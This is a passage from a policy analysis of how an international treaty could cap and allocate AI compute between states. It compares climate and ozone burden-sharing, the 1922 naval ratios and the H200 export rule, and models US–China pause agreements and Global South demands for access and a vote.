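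Under Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, poor countries' ability to meet their obligations "will depend upon" finance and technology transfer. A country that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because this support was inadequate can notify the other parties. Nobody may then start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have met to discuss the case.

A ten-year delay would be too long for compute. If India's 2 units grew at the world rate of 3.3-fold a year, they would become 72 units in three years, as many as the United States has now. A compute treaty would need a much shorter delay, and would need a ceiling during it even more than the Montreal Protocol did. The Multilateral Fund could pay factories to switch because chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Compute has no comparable substitute, so a compute fund would have to pay for power supply,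 local inspectors and access to foreign data centres.

### Responsibility for past compute

A state's past use of compute, unlike its past emissions, mostly leaves it with a lead in AI. This lead is a better reason to require leading states to share money or model access than to require them to switch off extra chips.

Some past compute may leave a lasting hazard, however. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so a dangerous model would stay dangerous for as long as people had copies. Published training methods also make later dangerous runs cheaper. Responsibility for these harms would not be proportional to the number of chips a country has. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a report from a Chinese-led body, credits open models such as those of China's DeepSeek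 with spreading AI capabilities and lowering their cost. A count of published models would therefore put more responsibility on China than a count of chips does. Nobody has an inventory of such harms comparable to national emission records, so this responsibility would be very hard to turn into a quota.

The case against AI developers is stronger in one respect than the case against early industrialists, who did not know what carbon dioxide would do. The heads of several leading American AI companies could not later claim ignorance of the danger, because they signed the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

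Measuring responsibility by compute would be surprisingly lenient on the leading states. Suppose the parties had to cut the world's compute from 100 units to 80 and divided the cut in proportion to what each held. Every state would lose 20 percent, the same result as grandfathering. In climate talks, historical responsibility differs from present emissions because rich countries have been emitting for two centuries. Counting past compute would change little, since most of the world's AI chips are less than a year old. To ask more of the leading states, negotiators would have to exempt small holders or make the percentage cut rise with a state's holdings.

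There is still a good reason to start with the states that created the risk. The next dangerous training run will most likely take place in the United States or China, which have the largest clusters, and cutting the African Union's single unit would prevent almost nothing. But this reason concerns future risk, and it applies only while the clusters stay where they are. If another state built a cluster of the same size tomorrow, it would be just as dangerous despite having no historical responsibility.

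### Ability to pay

Ability to pay can enter an allocation rule either as a larger quota for poor countries or as a larger burden for rich ones. Kulionis and colleagues give a formula for the quota version. They use economic output per employee, and other researchers use GDP per person. If p is a party's share of world population and g its share of world GDP, then g/p is its income relative to the world average, and its share of the cap is

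s = p × (g/p)^(−0.5) ÷ (the sum of the same quantity for all parties)

India, for example, has 18 percent of the population and 4 percent of GDP, so its relative income is 0.22. Raising that to the power −0.5 gives 2.1, and multiplying by 18 gives 38. The six parties' results add to 148, so India's share is 38/148, or 26 percent. Kulionis and colleagues also combine several rules, and the last column is the simple average of grandfathering, equal shares per person and ability to pay.

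| Party | Compute now (units) | Equal per person | Ability to pay | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| China | 10 | 17 | 12 | 13 |
| European Union | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| India | 2 | 18 | 26 | 15 |
| African Union | 1 | 19 | 32 | 17 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 37 | 27 | 25 |

The exponent is a political choice. An exponent of zero gives equal shares per person, while −1 would give the African Union more than 45 units. The rule also makes idle quotas a worse problem, because even at −0.5 the African Union would need at least 3.7 gigawatts of power to use its share.

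The burden version seems more natural, but it fails in a different way. Suppose the parties again had to cut 20 units and divided the cut in proportion to GDP.

| Party | Compute now (units) | Cut in proportion to compute | Cut in proportion to GDP | Left after the GDP cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 14.4 | 5.4 | 66.6 |
| China | 10 | 2 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| European Union | 5 | 1 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
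| India | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| African Union | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 2 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

Under a rule based on wealth, the European Union would lose 72 percent of its compute and the United States less than 8 percent. The American share of the remaining compute would rise to 83 percent. Europe would lose so much because it is rich but has few chips. GDP shares are better suited to dividing the cost of a treaty fund. If the fund were $10 billion a year, the United States would contribute $2.7 billion, the European Union $1.8 billion and China $1.7 billion.

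### Need for development

Need resembles ability to pay, and Kulionis and colleagues note that some researchers treat it as a special case of that principle. But a claim based on need ends once the need is met. If every state were allowed at least 500 H100-equivalents per million people, about a quarter of the world average, India would get roughly 4 units and the African Union 5. The ability-to-pay formula gives them 58 together. The other parties could agree to the need-based allocation much more easily.

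A guaranteed minimum quota permits a state to use compute but does not pay for the chips. The World Internet Conference cites an estimate that, relative to income per person, graphics processors often cost 10 to 30 times as much in African countries as in developed ones. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) add in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems, because of gaps in education, infrastructure and regulation. The needs of poorer states therefore support a modest guaranteed quota and a much larger programme of finance and training, but not a right to train frontier models unless a country cannot get the resulting services in any other way.

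### China as a developing country and a leading state

The climate convention and the Montreal Protocol classify China as a developing country, yet it has more AI compute than any state except the United States. Its position depends on whether states are differentiated by responsibility, ability to pay or need. With 10 percent of world compute, it is one of the two states with most responsibility for frontier risk. Its income per person is about the world average, so under a rule based on ability to pay it would be neither a large contributor nor a recipient. It could also claim need, because it has about 1,200 H100-equivalents per million people, which is below the world average of 2,100 and a thirtieth of the American figure.

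The World Internet Conference's report, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, proposes "differentiated responsibility-sharing" based on each country's level of development, technological capacity and governance. It cites the climate convention as a model. "Technologically leading developers" would be responsible for assessing and governing frontier models. The report does not settle whether China is a leading or a developing country, and by its own criteria China could be both. It does note that American private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly 12 times China's. Washington would presumably see the proposal as a way for its main rival to escape limits, and the Byrd–Hagel vote suggests that the Senate would oppose it.

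Fixed country lists go out of date and are hard to revise. South Korea joined the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in 1996 but stayed outside Annex I of the UN climate convention. China became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006, before the Kyoto Protocol's limits took effect, but had no limit under it. Countries that a list favours have a strong reason to block revisions, and consensus rules usually let them. A list for compute would be out of date within a few years. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, is a developing country in climate law, but it has discussed importing 500,000 advanced chips a year.

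The Montreal Protocol's test was better because it combined developing-country status with a measurement. A compute treaty could reserve special treatment for developing countries with less than a certain number of chips per person. At a threshold of 500 H100-equivalents per million people, India, with about 190, would qualify and China would not. Malaysia might not either, because of the data centres that Chinese companies rent there. At 1,500, China would qualify, so both sides would bargain over the threshold knowing that it would decide China's status. A second condition, that no state with more than 5 percent of the world's compute can qualify, would exclude China at any per-person threshold and still let India grow. However, a state near the 5 percent limit would gain by hiding chips or renting them abroad.

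### Where differentiation has to stop

The strongest objection to applying CBDR to AI is that the most dangerous training is equally dangerous whatever the income or history of the country that does it. The World Internet Conference describes a "barrel effect" from gaps in national regulation, since a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. If India could lawfully train what the United States could not, developers would also have a reason to move to India. The Rio Declaration itself offers some support for a uniform rule, because Principle 2 makes states responsible for preventing activities under their control from damaging other countries, with no allowance for poor states.

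A per-person ceiling cannot replace a uniform training threshold. Even a ceiling of 500 H100-equivalents per million people would allow India roughly 730,000 chips, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 16 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

Lagging states can fairly object that a uniform threshold favors leading states if those states keep the models they trained above it. They can also accept the threshold and ask for different burdens on other obligations. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) takes this approach, combining redistribution and technology transfer with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

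Financial contributions are the easiest burden to vary. If inspections cost $1 billion a year and states paid in proportion to their compute, the United States would pay $720 million and the African Union $10 million. If they paid in proportion to GDP, the United States would pay $270 million and the African Union $30 million. Monitoring standards can also vary. Principle 11 of the Rio Declaration recognises that one country's standards may impose unwarranted costs on another. Standards can also vary with the size of the facility, since a university with 100 chips needs less inspection than a company with 100,000.

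Deadlines leave less room for differentiation. MIRI's draft gives every state the same 120 days to consolidate its smaller clusters. A training run at the draft's ceiling takes about 12,000 H100-days, so a cluster of 30 H100s could not complete one in a year. Developing countries could safely have an extra year for clusters of up to 30 H100s, as long as owners did not link several together. An extra year would be riskier for larger clusters, since 100 unmonitored H100s could complete three such runs in that time.

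The Montreal Protocol's link between compliance and payment is also unsuitable for the threshold, because a state could then exceed it without facing proceedings whenever rich countries paid too little. The link could apply to reporting duties and the cost of domestic inspectors, where a lapse would be less dangerous. But lagging states would then be promising unconditionally not to exceed the threshold, in return for money that might not arrive. Wiaterek and Snoeij find that benefit sharing has rarely reduced inequalities of power. For example, countries that supply genetic resources for medical research usually fail to get the resulting pandemic products in exchange. Lagging states would therefore have good reason to insist that the first contributions be in the fund before the threshold takes effect.

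## Fixed ratios between the leading powers

Two rivals can set quotas without agreeing on what either deserves by bargaining over a ratio between their stocks. The result mostly reflects how each expects to fare if the talks fail. The naval powers did this for warships in 1922, and the United States and China could try it with compute.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty capped each country's capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the strongest weapons at sea. The five countries also agreed to build almost no new ones for ten years.

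| Country | Capital ships kept in 1922 (tons) | Long-term ceiling (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 501,000 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 580,000 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 301,000 | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 221,000 | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 183,000 | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had opened the conference by proposing that the three largest navies scrap 66 ships, many of them unfinished, and that existing strength determine the shares. This was grandfathering, and the delegates had to agree on how to measure existing strength. Hughes counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work done, which put Japan at about 60 percent of the American fleet. Japan's delegates wanted to count only finished ships, which put Japan at about 70 percent. Japanese planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be 50 percent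 larger than the defender's. The American fleet would be 43 percent larger than Japan's if the ratio were 70 percent, and 67 percent larger if it were 60 percent.

Japan accepted 60 percent. Its navy was taking about a third of the national budget, and the United States made about fifty times as much steel, so Japan would probably have ended up with a much worse ratio if the race had continued. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at most of their western Pacific bases, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, and let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list. Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60 percent because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams.

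Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the lower ratio and came to see it as a mark of inferiority. In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, limited smaller warships too. Japan was allowed about 70 percent as much tonnage as the United States across those classes, but only 60 percent in heavy cruisers. A nationalist shot the Japanese prime minister later that year. After Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931, war with the United States looked more likely. In 1934 Japan demanded the same ceiling as the United States and Britain, and both refused. That December Japan gave notice that it would leave the first treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936.

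Japan had to give two years' notice before leaving the naval treaty, and a battleship took about three years to build, so its rivals had some time to respond. A compute treaty could not use the same notice period, because the world's stock of AI chips would grow about 11-fold in two years at its present rate. The naval treaty also left a gap by limiting the size of each cruiser but not the number, and the large navies spent the 1920s building cruisers up to the size limit.

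### Parity between the United States and the Soviet Union

In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union settled on equal limits. Their first agreement on offensive missiles, in 1972, left the Soviet Union with 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054, partly because American missiles carried more warheads. Congress then asked that later treaties not leave the United States with lower limits. The 1979 treaty, which never entered into force, limited each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers. START, in 1991, limited each to 6,000 warheads, and New START, which ran until February 2026, limited each to 1,550. Equal limits were acceptable because the two arsenals were already similar in size and because each side could destroy the other many times over, so a few hundred extra warheads changed little. Neither condition holds for compute, since the United States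 has seven times as much as China and both would benefit from more.

In the worked example, the United States and China have 82 of the 100 units between them. At Japan's ratio of 5 to 3, the United States would have 51 of these and China 31. At parity, each would have 41. If negotiators followed Hughes and started from existing strength, the ratio would be about 7 to 1, but they would argue over smuggled chips, rented chips and half-built data centres, much as the delegates of 1921 argued over half-built ships.

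### The H200 rule

An American export rule is the closest thing so far to a numerical ratio between American and Chinese compute. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, an older chip with the H100's speed and more memory. The BIS rule that allows these sales case by case, published in the Federal Register (2026), took effect on 15 January. An exporter must certify that its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of its shipments to American customers for use in the United States. It must also show that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. BIS wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities would not exceed those of the United States.

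The 2 to 1 ratio applies to each chip model separately, and American companies can also buy newer chips that remain closed to China, so the overall American lead can exceed 2 to 1. Suppose American customers had bought 2 million H200s. China could then import 1 million, or 5.8 units, which would reduce the American lead from 7.2 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. Once Americans stopped buying H200s, China's allowance would stop growing, but the American stock of newer chips would keep growing.

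In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the H200 chips had reached China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing was now the obstacle, because it required its own import licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

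Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong warehouses by November. The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing's Import Curbs* also cites a July report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000, for training only, and wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese chips. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips of this generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. At about $30,000 a chip, that is 80,000 chips, so the estimate of 600,000 may be too high, unless buyers paid for most of them in other quarters or through other sellers.

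If all ten Chinese companies with American approval received 10,000 chips each, China would gain 0.6 units and the American lead would fall only to 6.8 to 1. If the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong entered mainland China, China would gain 3.5 units and the lead would fall to 5.3 to 1. Beijing is therefore holding back chips equal to about a third of China's present compute. Chinese companies do want them, and the asking price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year, to about $900,000.

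Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes Beijing's restrictions to its wish to depend less on American technology. Japan built the ships allowed under its 60 percent naval ratio in its own shipyards, but an H200 allowance would last only as long as Washington kept renewing it. China would probably insist that any ratio in a treaty include the right to make its own chips up to the limit.

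### US–China talks on AI

The United States and China are discussing AI, but there is no sign that they are discussing compute ratios. In September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

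In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump told the regional summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology, and that the two sides had yet to settle the details of the September channel. Three days before the meeting, Washington had announced its new rule on foreign data centres with Chinese customers, and China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A compute ratio would require Trump to accept much more international regulation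 than he rejected in Shenzhen.

### A model of a pause between two rivals

The ratio also affects whether a country could respond to cheating in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper, models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both countries stop improving their AI systems but continue safety research. Their compute keeps doubling every six months, about as fast as the world's stock of compute is growing now. Either country could secretly resume development.

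The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's discoveries. Learning from the leader is fast while the gap is wide and slows as the gap closes. A follower that has been keeping pace six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The leader has those 12 months to discover that the follower is cheating and restart its own programme.

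The leader does not need to be sure of catching a cheat. Each government compares three outcomes, which the paper values at 2.5 for a pause that both respect, 3.2 for cheating without being caught and 1 for an open race. If inspectors make m discoveries a month on average and the window is w months long, cheating does not pay as long as

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1) / (2.5 − 1)] = 0.38

With a 12-month window, 0.032 discoveries a month are enough to deter cheating. Inspectors would catch only 32 percent of cheats in time, but a cheat who is caught loses the benefits of the pause and ends up in a race. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the pause is worth to it. At the cost Gan assumes, that limits monitoring to 0.056 discoveries a month, so the window has to last at least 6.9 months.

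The window shrinks even if everybody complies, because compute keeps growing and a secret programme that starts later has more chips. It falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, after which the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth, and it is down to 5.7 months after two years. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. Committing the follower to as much safety research as the leader instead extends it to month 25.5, because the pause becomes safer and worth more to both.

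A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months through its own research alone. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for, so the agreement could not start. It could start if monitoring cost half as much.

Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments borrowed from a forecasting group, and there is no evidence to guide the values placed on surviving and on controlling AI. The results are sensitive to these choices. If the model uses the much higher catastrophe risks of the scenario it is based on, the agreement works only from about month 6 to month 10. Before that, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheat overtake it than resume racing. The direction of the effects is therefore more useful than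 the dates.

### Why equal compute is fairer and harder to keep

Gan does not apply the model to China, but an appendix gives a formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader:

T = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) / κ]

T is the catch-up time in months at the start of the pause, and L is the lag, here six months. κ is the follower's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's, modeled as the square root of the compute ratio. γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, 0.058. If quotas froze both countries' compute, the same model would give T = (1 − e^(−γL)) / (γκ). The table applies both formulas to the 82 units that the United States and China have in the worked example.

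| Ratio | US units | China's units | Catch-up time if compute keeps growing (months) | Catch-up time if quotas freeze compute (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 to 1 (today) | 72 | 10 | 10.0 | 13.6 |
| 2 to 1 | 55 | 27 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 5 to 3 | 51 | 31 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 41 | 41 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

With a required window of 6.9 months, only today's ratio would support an agreement while compute keeps growing. If compute were frozen, an agreement at 2 to 1 would be barely possible. A freeze would also stop the window from shrinking during the pause, which is a good reason to combine a pause with compute quotas. These rough figures treat all of a country's chips as available for research, and the figure in the first row would fall to about eight months if China also learned from American models.

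Equal compute is still fairer in an important sense. Neither country would have to accept permanent inferiority, which many Japanese officers objected to in the naval ratio. China would also be much better able to respond if the United States cheated. In Gan's main example, the United States would have a 12-month window, and China is simply assumed to have the same. A leader with seven times the compute could pull away quickly, and China might not consider even a year enough time to respond.

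Inequality can also weaken an agreement by making the follower more tempted to cheat. If the leader expects to win 60 percent of control over AI in an open race, rather than half, the follower gains less from the pause, and in Gan's example the agreement fails after month 2.9. Equal compute would probably even out those odds, but not enough to make up for the shorter window. Even if the follower expected to win 55 percent, the agreement would need a window of 5.4 months, and parity gives only 4.4. At Gan's monitoring cost, an agreement at parity, the ratio China would find fairest, therefore cannot hold. At half that cost, the required window falls to 3.4 months, and every ratio in the table could support an agreement at the start. Cheaper inspections could therefore make it easier for Washington to offer China better terms.

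### Plan A and its critics

*AI 2040: Plan A*, released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed published plan for a US–China deal. The group makes forecasts, but it presents this scenario as a recommendation. In it, the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and delay superintelligence until 2040. In Gan's summary, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips, all training takes place in audited clusters, and research is open to view.

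That summary includes no ratio between American and Chinese compute. One critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, cites numerical caps from the plan, but these are worldwide and depend on how much privacy users get. For example, services that never store consumers' conversations could use 100,000 H100-equivalents in total. The closest figures to national shares come from a forecast in Europe 2031, which follows unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. It assumes that China's share of compute, measured in gigawatts, will rise from about 11 percent to about 15 percent by 2031. That would leave the United States with a little under 70 percent. Japan accepted a fixed ratio partly because it expected to fall further behind without one. China would have less reason to accept one if its share were growing as forecast.

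Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the AI 2040 plan avoids the question of who keeps the lead. The plan would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which would attract Beijing but probably be unacceptable to Washington. A deal that protected a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Any numerical ratio would face the same objections, but it would at least force the two sides to bargain over a number.

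The critical essay mainly faults the plan for lacking a procedure to settle disputes. Each country could destroy the other's compute if it was willing to lose its own, but according to the essay, the plan includes almost nothing about how they would resolve a disagreement before that point. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators are content, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a mutual ban. The essay contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute rules are meant to produce different results than a contest of power would. It argues that without such rules, neither government is likely to put its economy at its rival's mercy.

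A coauthor of the plan replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and decided that a loose arrangement was best. The coauthor invited the critic to propose a better one and argued that openness about research, combined with the mutual threat, would still improve on the present situation. The critic answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing. In a nuclear standoff, radar can detect incoming missiles, but with AI the warning might come from a panel of experts who disagree, and one side might use the threat for reasons unrelated to safety.

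The critic has the stronger case on whether governments would sign. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in 1972 by creating the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both sides raised doubts about compliance in private, without a judge or votes. A commission like this could handle most disputes over a compute ratio, since inspectors can recount chips. It would help less with the 2031 episode, where the two governments agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk to accept.

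## What the Global South and middle powers ask for

In the worked example, a ratio between the United States and China would divide 82 of the 100 units. The countries with the other 18 units have about four-fifths of the world's people, but the United States and China could settle a ratio without them. Since 2024, the governments of those other countries have mostly asked for access, capacity and benefit sharing, at the United Nations and at summits in New Delhi, Geneva and Shanghai. These terms cover four different claims: to own and host compute, to use compute or models hosted in other countries, to share in the income from AI, and to vote on the rules.

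The claims use up quotas in different ways. Suppose Kenya wants hospital AI services that need 10,000 H100s, and a treaty counts chips by territory.

| Kenya's claim | What Kenya would get | Quota used |
|---|---|---|
| To own and host | A data centre in Nairobi | 0.06 units of Kenya's |
| To use | Guaranteed time on chips in Virginia | 0.06 units of the United States' |
| To share in the income | A yearly payment | None until Kenya spends the money on compute |
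| To vote | A seat on the body that sets the cap | None |

A government that asks for "access to compute" could mean a data centre at home or computing time abroad. Without a cap, this ambiguity does little harm and makes declarations easier to sign. Under a territorial cap, the choice between the two would determine which country's quota the chips count against.

### Minimum compute in every country

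The UN's work on owning compute started with its High-level Advisory Body on AI, a panel of experts that the Secretary-General appointed. The panel's September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". The panel estimated that this would take $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies, for talent, compute, training data and models. That was less than 1 percent of private investment in AI in 2023.

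In the same month, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options". The UN (2025) published his proposals the following July. He considered it "critical that countries establish a minimum compute infrastructure" open to both public bodies and private companies. He expected this minimum to be similar in every country at first, regardless of population or GDP. It therefore resembles the equal minimum per state that a quota treaty could guarantee. If the minimum were 1,000 H100s per country, the 193 UN members would together need 1.1 of the 100 units.

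The Secretary-General's report sorts countries into five tiers of AI capacity, from 0 to 4. A country in tier 0 has unreliable electricity, few AI experts and usually no national AI strategy. The report recommends that it start with a little local compute, supplemented by cloud services, and use both to adapt existing models. Countries in tier 2 have national data centres or similar clusters, and those in tier 4 train their own large models. The report describes what a country must do to move from each tier to the next, up to tier 4.

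The Secretary-General proposed a Global Fund for AI of $1 billion to $3 billion to move a first group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. One unit of compute would cost about $5.3 billion at 2025 prices, so the whole fund would buy 0.2 to 0.6 units even if it spent nothing on training people or collecting data. But $3 billion divided among 50 countries would buy each of them about 1,900 H100s, enough to train a model at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in under a week.

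Much less money than this had arrived. The fund was still a proposal when the Secretary-General reported. The advisory body had found that the digital programme of the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which finances development goals, had paid for only one project, worth $250,000. Larger promises came from elsewhere. In early 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund, enough for about 11 units of chips, and the European Union announced €200 billion of AI investment. The Secretary-General warned that several such announcements did not identify who would pay. He also said the new money might not reach 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa.

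The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2024 also treats computing infrastructure as something African states need to build. India has gone further than most. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, officials discussed a national plan to deploy more than 38,000 AI chips as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). If each chip matched an H100, the chips would amount to 0.2 units, about a tenth of India's present compute. Saurabh Garg, an Indian official, also outlined Maitri, a platform through which countries could share AI resources.

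Poor countries may be unwise to spend scarce money on chips. The World Bank points out that owners must replace their hardware often, run it themselves and pay for it while it stands idle, whereas cloud customers pay only for what they use. The bank therefore recommends regional data centres and subsidies for small firms and researchers who rent compute. Hosting can also strain richer countries. Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore have paused construction of new data centres to protect their power grids.

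Renting is expensive for heavy users, and providers charge for moving data to another provider. For most countries in tier 0, renting still makes more economic sense than owning, and the main reason to own is control.

### Access to compute and models abroad

The claim to use received its widest endorsement from governments at the New Delhi summit. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed the summit's declaration, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The endorsers recognised the importance of "enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources", but the declaration never mentions compute. It describes the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to promote access to basic AI resources, as "voluntary and non-binding".

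The supporters include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Governments this hostile to one another could sign the same text partly because it did not require any of them to supply anything.

At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in" access for developing countries, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Think7, a network of think tanks that advises the G7, had made a similar proposal that February. Its *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026) described access to AI as "fragile and reversible" because a few providers can withdraw it. It recommended binding access rights, clauses to guarantee continuity of service, and infrastructure under shared ownership or joint control.

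Events that summer supported the warning. In June 2026 the US government abruptly pulled Anthropic's most advanced models over security concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order*. American officials also pressed leading labs to limit foreign access to their best models. China was promoting its cheap open models as the alternative, but its officials had also discussed limits with companies. People familiar with the early talks said one option was to restrict foreign access to top Chinese models (The Business Times' *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all*).

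Owning some compute makes foreign models more useful to a state that lags in AI. If the United States and China both cut it off, a country with a few thousand chips could keep running the published models it had already downloaded. It would gradually fall behind, but its hospitals and ministries could still use AI.

China's own offers have so far involved skills and applications. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a July 2026 speech to a conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. He also promised AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, and help for 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system. The new support he listed included no chips or computing time. Places on training courses do not use up a quota, so China could keep all of these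 promises under a cap.

### A share of the income

The claim to income is the vaguest of the four. The South Centre, an intergovernmental policy organisation of developing countries, asked in Geneva for "benefit-sharing among all stakeholders" (*Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). It worried that developing countries would come to depend on foreign AI systems, including some that companies had trained on those countries' own data. Countries that supplied data for systems they later had to buy would have a reason to ask for payment as well as access.

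More concretely, the Secretary-General's financing report proposes that large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions to the Global Fund for AI. Raising $1 billion a year would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $10 trillion at the lower one. The idea draws on an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that pace, the fund would take about 8 years to reach $1 billion and 23 years to reach $3 billion.

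Governments such as France collect the airline charge as a tax, whereas technology companies could stop donating at any time. The Secretary-General also considered bonds that donor governments would repay, and debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI. All of these would finance a minimum but give poor countries no lasting stake in the profits of AI companies, even though a cap would probably increase those profits by making compute scarce.

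### A vote on the rules

The South Centre's statement to the Geneva meeting is much clearer about votes: "The governance of AI cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone." KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres making the same point in Shanghai eleven days later: "Every nation needs a seat at the table." The leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had also called in 2025 for the United Nations to lead on AI governance.

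The Geneva dialogue included the Global South and middle powers but gave them little power. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended and that some called for more investment in computing power. The UN Innovation Network's summary of the results, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, reports broad agreement that poor countries need "capacity, not access alone". The dialogue's present mandate ends with its next meeting, in New York in May 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China.

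China has set up a second forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, a year after China proposed it. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* names Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia, Belarus and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The agreement commits the organisation to "joint contribution for shared benefit", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Membership may give these countries some influence over Chinese-led programmes, but none over the 72 units in the United States.

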